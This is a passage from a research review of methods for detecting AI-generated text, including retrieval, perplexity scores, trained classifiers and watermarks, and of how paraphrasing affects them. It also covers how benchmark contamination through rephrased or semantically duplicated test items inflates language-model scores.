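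Texts on the same subject are a particular problem because they share content even when neither comes from the other. Guo and colleagues tested this with pairs of news articles about the same event, which they counted as not copied. BM25 flagged 71% of the pairs, and the average version of their own measure flagged 63%. A classifier trained on how the gain was spread across the text flagged only two of the 1,600 pairs (0.125%). The test included no known copies, so it does not show how many this classifier would miss.

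A match in meaning is also weaker evidence of copying than a match in words. Two texts that share an unusual run of fifty words almost certainly have a common origin, but two authors can easily describe the same event or method independently. Guo and colleagues therefore warn that even a clear gain does not prove that one document came from the other.

### Storing everything a model writes

A search by meaning still needs a stored text to match. For an essay a chatbot has just written, that text can only be the provider's own copy. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* proposes storing model outputs for this purpose, which would make even a new essay findable as soon as it is written. Detection would not depend on how human the essay sounds, so text from better models would be no harder to detect.

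The experiments used models that are now long out of date, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. The search always matched unaltered outputs. When the store grew from one million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrased passages that the search found fell from 98% to 97% for text in the style of Project Gutenberg's books and from 90% to 80% for text in the style of Wikipedia. By the paper's conservative estimate, a popular chatbot in 2023 answered five million queries a day, so the largest store held about three days' worth of responses. These figures don't establish how well the search would work on several years of output.

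BM25 did better than embeddings here too, even though the texts were not technical papers. In a harder test, the store held answers from three models to the same questions. BM25 found 95% of one model's most heavily paraphrased answers, and embeddings found 75%. Given only the first 20 words of a text, BM25 found less than a quarter of the paraphrases, and results levelled off at around 50 words.

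*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists searching stored outputs among the effective defences against paraphrasing. Later work found that repeated rewriting makes this search much less reliable, though Ghosal and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the rewriting destroyed the original meaning or the search failed to match it.

False matches can arise when a model recites something a person wrote. If a chatbot has ever reproduced the Gettysburg Address for a user, the store will contain Lincoln's speech as an AI output. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the training data and treat a text that appears in both places as a probable recitation.

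Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that all of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill about five terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk. Privacy is a harder problem, because even if the service answers only yes or no, anyone could submit a guess at a private text and learn whether the chatbot had produced it. The remedies Krishna and colleagues propose include limiting the number of queries and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers, who agree not to misuse the service.

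People in the EU can also ask a company to delete their data, which would let a cheating student remove the evidence. Krishna and colleagues believe detection is a good enough reason to override such requests temporarily, but this is their own reading of the law. Ghosal and colleagues caution that data protection rules may limit what companies can store. They also see a possible use in court, where the parties to a case could request access to the stored data.

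Since each store covers only one provider, the scheme also depends on cooperation between companies. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI provider's system. Companies that sign the European code of practice must make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. But the code leaves keeping a store optional, although its first draft required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Even if every company kept a store, none would contain text from a model that someone had downloaded and run on their own computer.

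## The case for looking for signals in the output itself

A detector that measures a property of the text itself doesn't need a reference set or a store of users' conversations, so it can test a sentence that nobody has written before.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. People don't choose words this way, so model-written text differs statistically from human text. A detector can look for these differences using probabilities or a trained classifier, or the company running the model can add a signal deliberately.

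### How probable a model finds the text

The simplest test asks a language model how surprising it finds a text. The usual measure is log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the log-perplexity would be log 8, or about 2.08. If the probability were one in two, it would be about 0.69. Machine text tends to score lower than human text because models mostly pick tokens to which other models also assign high probability.

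However, the prompt can make this comparison misleading. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Anyone who has read the request expects both words in the answer, but a detector normally has only the answer. According to a model called Falcon, this answer was less predictable than the average human text, so a simple perplexity test would have attributed it to a person.

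Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, get around this by comparing a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Their idea is that a model's own text lies near a local peak of probability, so that almost any small change makes it less likely. A person's text lies at no such peak, and a change may make it more or less likely. The method has three steps:

1. A second model blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps. It does this up to 100 times.
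2. The model under suspicion calculates the log-probability of the original x and of each altered version x̃.
3. The detector computes d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃), and flags the passage if d is large.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI-generated passage has a log-probability of −300 and its altered versions average −320, so d is 20. A human passage might have a log-probability of −350 and altered versions that average −352, so d is only 2, although the human passage is less probable overall. Mitchell and colleagues also divide d by the spread of the altered versions' log-probabilities, which improves the results a little.

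The DetectGPT paper reports accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. For Wikipedia-style passages by the same model, it reached only 0.79.

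DetectGPT works best with access to the model that wrote the text, and it is slow because it scores 100 altered versions of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) takes far less computation because it instead compares the actual token at each position with the alternatives the model predicts there.

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, needs neither altered versions nor the model that wrote the text. It uses two closely related models and divides the log-perplexity by a quantity called the log cross-perplexity:

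B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to the other model, averaged over the text. It estimates how surprising a machine's continuation would be in the same place. An odd subject like the capybara raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so much of its effect cancels out. Human texts average a score of about 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

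On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of the texts by ChatGPT with a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, without training on any ChatGPT output. It also correctly classified 99.67% of a set of essays by non-native English speakers, whose writing several commercial detectors of the time often mislabeled as machine-written. In languages scarce in its models' training data, it rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text.

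Researchers still use and extend these methods. *SPADE* (2026) runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with newer models from the Llama and Qwen families. It also includes NTS, a 2026 method that scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference as its signal. The temperature setting controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A trained classifier learns from examples what distinguishes machine text, whereas probability scores require someone to decide this in advance. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, built a typical classifier from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019. They added a final layer with two outputs, "human" and "machine", and trained the network on thousands of labelled texts. Training adjusts the network's weights whenever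 its answer is wrong, and the network can learn any regularity in wording or structure that helps it classify the texts.

A random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, combined RoBERTa and Binoculars with five simple measurements, including average word length, punctuation frequency and variation in sentence length. The combination scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall. RoBERTa, Binoculars and the set of measurements each scored between 0.72 and 0.76 alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

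A classifier is limited by its training examples. Mitchell and colleagues object that trained detectors tend to overfit to the topics in their training data, and that developers have to train a new one for each new model. Text length can also cause errors. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the threshold of a classifier called RADAR so that it flagged 1% of ordinary human documents. At the same threshold, it flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Binoculars stayed stable on short texts, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged no more human texts than before but detected less than half as many machine texts.

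### Planting a signal

Both kinds of detector depend on differences that nobody designed, and that may shrink as models improve. A watermark creates a difference on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list scheme, which changes only how the model picks its next token:

1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number.
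2. That number seeds a random generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before converting the scores to probabilities.
4. The model draws its next token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a green and a red word were equally suitable, the green one would have an 88% chance of being chosen. But after "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability stays above 99%. The watermark therefore affects the text mainly where several words would do, which limits the damage to quality.

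Anyone who knows the hash function and the random generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the share expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about one unmarked text in 30,000 exceeds. If someone rewrites the text and only 108 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked text in eight scores that high, so the count no longer shows that the text was marked.

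The case for signals is strongest here because the false positive rate follows from how the lists are drawn. The auditor doesn't have to estimate it from a sample of human writing that may leave out some groups. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use green words at the chance rate, whatever their style. Repetition is an exception because a phrase that happens to be green counts each time it appears, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting it only once.

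In a test on 200-token texts from a small model, the watermark detector identified 98.4% of them at a threshold of 4. Most of those it missed were passages in which the model had little choice of words.

Google's Gemini chatbot uses another scheme, SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, called tournament sampling. A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a set of scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the program draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with repeats, from the model's probabilities. It pairs them at random and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs under the second function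 and the remaining two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion candidates per token. In practice a program can adjust the model's probabilities round by round, as *TextSeal* (2026) describes, without holding the tournament. The detector then averages the scores of all the tokens in a text:

Score = (1/mT) Σ Σ g(token)

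Here m is the number of scoring functions g, and the sums run over functions and tokens. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average higher. *TextSeal* turns the total into a z-score by subtracting the expected value and dividing by the standard deviation. When each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this is the green-list test with γ = 0.5, applied to mT scores instead of T tokens.

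Tournament sampling with exactly two competitors per match leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over the random seeds, whereas a green list with a fixed bonus changes them. In a live trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users' ratings showed no sign that the watermark had lowered quality.

Both schemes depend on uncertainty in the model's choice of next word. Dathathri and colleagues note that this uncertainty tends to be lower in larger and more advanced models, which leaves less room for a watermark. Watermarking also can't identify text from models whose operators don't use it.

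### Is there a limit no detector can pass?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. To find the TV, take any set of possible texts and compare the probability that a machine's text falls in it with the probability that a human's does. The TV is the largest gap that any set produces. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem says that

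AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts a detector flags form a set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula gives the area under the highest curve that this limit allows.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

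The last column shows that a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of machine texts while accusing 1% of human writers.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with artificial data and with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The distance shrank as the models grew, but to measure it they had to reduce the whole vocabulary to five groups of tokens. They acknowledge that nobody can estimate the true distance precisely from samples. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that the distance depends on model size, since DetectGPT still did well on the largest public models of the time. They suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards answers people like over accurate imitation of human text, may increase the distance.

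Watermarks partly avoid the limit. A watermark makes machine text differ from human text by design, so the total variation distance can be close to 1 even for a model that otherwise writes like a person. Rewriting the text can reduce the distance again.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If each post gives a slight hint, the hints add up, and the distance between a whole collection of machine posts and a whole collection of human ones approaches 1 exponentially fast. To reach an AUROC of ε when the distance for a single sample is δ, the number of samples n must grow in proportion to

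(1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the difference between human and machine text therefore quadruples the number of samples required. If δ is exactly zero, no number is enough.

This result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same kind of writer, so it does not cover an account that a person and a chatbot share. It also assumes the best possible detector, which compares the exact probability of the texts under the human and machine distributions, but nobody knows these distributions. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples, such as sentences on one topic, and find that the number of samples required rises with the strength of the dependence.

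Their experiments with real detectors also support this. Giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved as the texts got longer.

The watermark test shows the same effect. In the rewritten text, 54% of the tokens were green, which gave a z of 1.1 for 200 tokens. A text of 2,500 tokens with the same share has 1,350 green ones, compared with 1,250 expected by chance, which gives a z of 4. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), volunteers rewrote marked text to try to remove the watermark. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find it again, with the false positive rate set to one in 100,000. After machine paraphrasing, the AUROC was above 0.85 at 200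 tokens and above 0.9 at 600.

Both results can be true, and which one matters depends on how much text there is. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the amount varies with the application. A platform may have a thousand posts from one account, but a teacher usually has one essay and can't get another 2,500 tokens of it.

### Detection rates after paraphrasing

Early tests were discouraging. Sadasivan and colleagues reported in 2023 that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. More recent evaluations have had mixed results.

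Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on texts from eight subject areas, before and after one round of machine paraphrasing. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, and the actual rate averaged 1.1% on documents held back for checking. The table shows six of the nine. Lastde is a probability-based detector that treats the token probabilities as a time series.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detected before | Detected after |
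|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |

After paraphrasing, all nine detectors found fewer machine texts, but the AUROC rose for five of them. Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphrasing model leaves its own signature and makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. Many machine texts that had scored low then score above typical human texts, which raises the AUROC, but they still don't reach the strict threshold. Binoculars was one of the five, so a buyer who looked only at the AUROC would think it had improved.

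The losses for the best detectors are modest, but even before paraphrasing, Binoculars detected only three quarters of the machine texts, well below the 90% that Hans and colleagues reported at a much stricter threshold. The difference probably comes from the texts, since for eight of the nine detectors, which model wrote the text mattered more than any alteration. Most of those models are now several years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

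Shportko and Verbitsky found a larger drop with a commercial rewriting service, which lowered the F1 score of Binoculars from 0.750 to 0.553 and that of their trained RoBERTa classifier from 0.759 to 0.659. They describe RoBERTa as almost unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of ten points. They tested only 201 rewritten texts and 201 human ones, and did not report false positive rates after rewriting. A similar loss can occur when nobody is trying to avoid detection. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarizing or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the balanced accuracy of trained classifiers (the average of their accuracy on human and on machine text) by 12 to 13 points from nearly perfect scores.

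Watermark detection works better on unmodified text but declines more when the text is rewritten. In the tests in *SAMark* (2026), SynthID-Text identified 99% to 100% of unmodified texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but 23% to 59% after various kinds of rewriting. *SAMark* proposes a watermark that puts the signal into the meaning of the text instead of individual tokens. This watermark held up better in most of the tests, as expected, since a paraphrase should keep the meaning.

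Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report the worst results. They tested two green-list schemes and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. The detectors recognized only 5 to 9 of the 30 marked texts per scheme before any rewriting, and almost none of those after paraphrasing. Neither green-list scheme flagged any of 237 paraphrased human texts, while the SynthID version flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%. With so few texts and such low initial detection, the results are better evidence about these set-ups than about watermarks in general. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a larger evaluation from 2025 in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%.

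Most evaluations alter only the machine texts, although people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. Shill and Nandi therefore applied the same alterations to human documents. One alteration, invisible to a reader, caused a simple probability-based detector to flag 98% of the human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Cleaning the text before scoring it brought the rate back to 1%. When both human and machine texts were altered, no detector showed a significant gain in AUROC from any alteration, including paraphrasing. A false positive rate measured on unaltered text may be far too low for documents that have passed through other software, unless the detector cleans them first.

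### Machine origin and wrongdoing

The main objection to intrinsic signals is that people who use detectors usually care about copying, harm or misconduct, and machine origin does not establish any of these. Even a teacher with a perfect detector would not know whether a student had broken a rule, because some courses let students polish their prose with a chatbot.

Tests for machine-written text can give the wrong answer on text that models have memorized. The US Constitution gets a Binoculars score of 0.76, well on the machine side, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell below the threshold. Models have seen these texts so often that every word is predictable, so Binoculars may flag a copy that a person typed out. Watermark tests tend to make the opposite error and miss text that a model produced. A model that recites a passage from memory has almost no choice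 of words and so no room for the watermark, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their undetected texts typically involved such recitation.

Even a clearly present watermark can have several explanations. Tamim and Khan list direct generation, traces inherited by a second model that trained on marked text, and deliberate forgery. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an early green-list scheme could be forged, so that text written by a person carried a model's watermark.

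Supporters can answer that people sometimes want to know whether a machine wrote a text. The European code of practice requires companies to mark AI text whether or not it is harmful, and a platform may ban automated accounts regardless of what they post. Developers also want to keep machine text out of training data, though Hans and colleagues warn that a filter based on Binoculars would remove famous human texts too.

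The reply is weaker for accusations of cheating. A signal can help a teacher decide which essays to look at again, but the teacher would then need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay.

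## Does a benchmark that passes an overlap check measure real ability?

A benchmark score should show how well a model handles problems it was not trained on. Developers therefore use n-gram searches to remove test questions from the training data. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley and Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed that finding no matches in such a search guarantees little.

### Rephrased test questions

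In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three popular benchmarks. One GSM8K math problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and answer. A 10-gram search did not match the two versions. They then trained small open models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

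| Model | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU (exam questions) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then far ahead of models like CodeLlama, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Even training on C versions of the HumanEval problems raised CodeLlama's Python score to 48.2.

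With embeddings alone, a reworded history question was hard to tell apart from other history questions, so Yang and colleagues used embeddings only to pick candidates and had GPT-4 compare each one with the test question. In CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 wrote, this check found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, apparently included by accident.

How matches are judged makes a large difference to the result of an overlap check. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, for questions from the cybersecurity benchmark CyberMetric-500. An n-gram search found none, while embedding similarity flagged 33.2%. After a language model reviewed the matches, 2.2% remained. Embeddings tend to rate all security texts as similar because they share so much vocabulary.

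The 2023 experiment trained the Llama models on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, far more exposure than they would get from a real corpus, which contains a few such items among billions of documents. It showed that reworded questions can raise scores without being detected by an n-gram check, but not that they had raised any published score.

### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looks for reworded test items in the training data of a real model, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The study calls a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The wording, the story and even the programming language may differ, and the training problem may be more general than the test problem. The search had three steps:

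1. An embedding model processed a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the later fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight processors.
2. For each test item, the researchers ranked the texts in each of five datasets by cosine similarity and kept the top 0.1%. From these they took either the 100 closest or a random 100.
3. One language model judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate. A stronger one then checked whether the training item in each flagged pair supplied the algorithm needed for the test item.

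The researchers applied all three steps to two programming benchmarks: MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of competition problems. They found at least one semantic duplicate in the training data for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different function that does the same thing.

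The study then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
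| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

These rates would probably be higher on an unfiltered corpus, since the Allen Institute had already removed some of the easiest copies to find. Even so, they confirm the gap that the report on *K2-Horizon* acknowledges in its n-gram search, and show that it is large.

The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Allen Institute reports the model's score on this benchmark. During reinforcement learning, the score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%, which the study attributes to the copies. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in an earlier stage where the search found no duplicates. An n-gram search for ZebraLogic in the reinforcement learning data should have found the copies, so the fault was presumably in how the developers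 applied the check, not in the match rule. They have since corrected the error.

### How far to trust the judges

One false flag is enough to count a test item as contaminated, so the 76% and the 100% depend heavily on the judges' false positive rate. To measure errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and had the judge classify each one ten times. On MBPP, the judge called unrelated pairs duplicates 4.5% of the time. At that rate, a test item with 100 candidates and no real duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.955^100). The second judge should remove many of these flags, but it would have to remove nearly all of them for the two percentages to be reliable.

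The judge did better on CodeForces and made no such mistake on the 46 hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but that is a small sample for detecting rare mistakes. The study considered up to 500 candidates for each CodeForces problem and confirmed 1,150 pairs, about two and a half per problem. If both judges wrongly accepted only half a percent of the candidates, that would produce about as many pairs.

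Other results make it very unlikely that most of the pairs are mistakes. The share of duplicates is close to zero among pairs with low similarity and reaches 60% to 85% above a cosine similarity of 0.8. For about 90% of MBPP exercises, the single closest match was a duplicate, which an error rate of a few percent cannot explain. For CodeForces that share is 28.4%, which is a safer minimum than 76%.

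The study also has good reasons for calling its figures lower bounds. The judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. The true share for CodeForces may well be above 76%, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that duplicates exist.

### Training on duplicates

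To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on synthetic duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. MuSR, for instance, consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of clues, so the researchers could generate a new story from the same tree. If the model only memorized answers, its scores would improve only on the half whose duplicates it had trained on.

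| Benchmark (score before) | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| | New stories from the same clues | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
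| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training on duplicates added about 20 points to both halves. The model had never seen the answers to the second half, so it had evidently learned how such mysteries work. The researchers call this shallow generalization, a gain that extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, exact copies also raised the score on the unseen half, by 6.5 points, although many of those puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data. Among semantic duplicates, paraphrases hardly helped, and puzzles that the researchers had shuffled, paraphrased and moved to new subjects lowered the score by more than eight points.

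Exact copies may have a different effect when they are in a model's pretraining data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models, with up to 344 million parameters, trained on web text that contained copies of the MATH test set. Their scores rose with the number of copies, but the study attributes the improvement to superficial memorization rather than generalization. The exact copies of MBPP had a similar effect on Olmo 3, raising its score by almost 17 points on the half it was trained on and by two points on the other half.

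A further experiment used a more realistic dose. For MBPP, 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were semantic duplicates, so about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate a given exercise. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models did after training on clean data. (A summary of an earlier version, *soft contamination*, gave 13 to 19 points.)

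The rate of duplicates is natural only for MBPP, whose exercises are among the most common tasks in programming. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, so the 10 to 11 points are not an estimate of how much any published MuSR score is inflated. The duplicates also made up 5% of the training set, because duplicates of all 125 mysteries were included at once. The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing of the three. After five passes, its two versions did equally well on the unseen mysteries, while both Qwen models already showed a clear difference between versions. Part of Olmo 3's later gap arose because its clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

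### Contamination or ordinary learning?

The MBPP tasks for which the search found duplicates include standard exercises such as flattening a nested list, calculating the volume of a sphere and picking out the even numbers in a list. Programmers write such functions all the time, and a model could hardly learn Python from a corpus without them. A model that saw these functions in training and then writes them correctly has not cheated, just as a student has not cheated by practising long division before an exam.

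In 63% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. For example, one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch in a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. A model that works out this conversion has shown some ability, even if it learned the algorithm elsewhere.

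The claim that the gains are shallow is hard to assess because most of the control benchmarks are weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before the training and about the same afterwards, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing. A model that can barely do a test is unlikely to show a modest improvement on it. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Only MBPP had a suitable control, HumanEval, and the gain carried over to it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on the unseen half of MBPP.

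The comparison with similar texts that are not duplicates has a related weakness. The training texts closest to the MuSR mysteries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a mystery puzzle, so it is unsurprising that training on them did not help the model solve one. On the unseen half of MBPP, training on semantic duplicates gave a score 4.8 points higher than training on similar texts, which is about one standard error of the difference.

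The study acknowledges much of this, describing its controls as imperfect and warning against reading the results as a debunking of language models. It also discusses the objection that developers may want to train on every common task, leaving few tasks for which a model is unprepared. It argues that developers should then say that their scores no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems.

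That seems a fair answer, and it means the problem depends on what the score is used to show. A company that wants a model to write everyday Python functions need not care that the training data was full of them. But if someone cites MBPP as evidence that a model can solve problems unlike its training data, the similar examples in that data seriously weaken the evidence, even when the benchmark passes an n-gram check. The study supports this objection much better than the claim that the gains are shallow.

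### Comparing old questions with new ones

When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. The most direct way is to compare its scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training cutoff.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) does this with JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the May 2025 exam than on the exams from 2019 to 2024, while open models did about as well on both. The study concludes that familiarity with the older exams had at most a modest effect. The new exam had only 190 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and the drop might be partly due to chance.

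New questions may also be harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a reasoning model on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It reached a final answer on 62.0% of the old problems and only 36.7% of the new ones, and every answer it reached on a new problem was right. The study attributes the gap to difficulty. That is plausible but doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that half remembers a solution might also finish more often.

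A new date does not guarantee new content either. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) had six models write fact-checking articles and measured how closely their evidence resembled the evidence in articles by human fact-checkers. In every model, the resemblance was weaker for claims from late 2025 than for those in an older benchmark, but some of the recent claims still showed signs of contamination. Rumours come back, so a newly published fact-check can deal with an old claim.

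### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting an old question avoids some of these difficulties, because the new version tests the same skill. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. A model that has memorized the published wording should do better on the originals. The paraphrases can be harder for everyone, however, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap of a clean model:

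effect = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for a clean model

On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short text, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. Without the subtraction, the check would have indicated contamination almost everywhere.

Xiao and Cheng tried the method on 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on single benchmarks, most of them on leaked test items. It flagged 62% to 75% of the models in each group that had trained on original test questions. It flagged neither of the two control models, which had trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate practice material. But it also missed every model that had trained on the paraphrases, because these had memorized the paraphrases rather than the originals. A third set, of newly written items, made these models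 detectable, because they scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new items after the same kind of correction.

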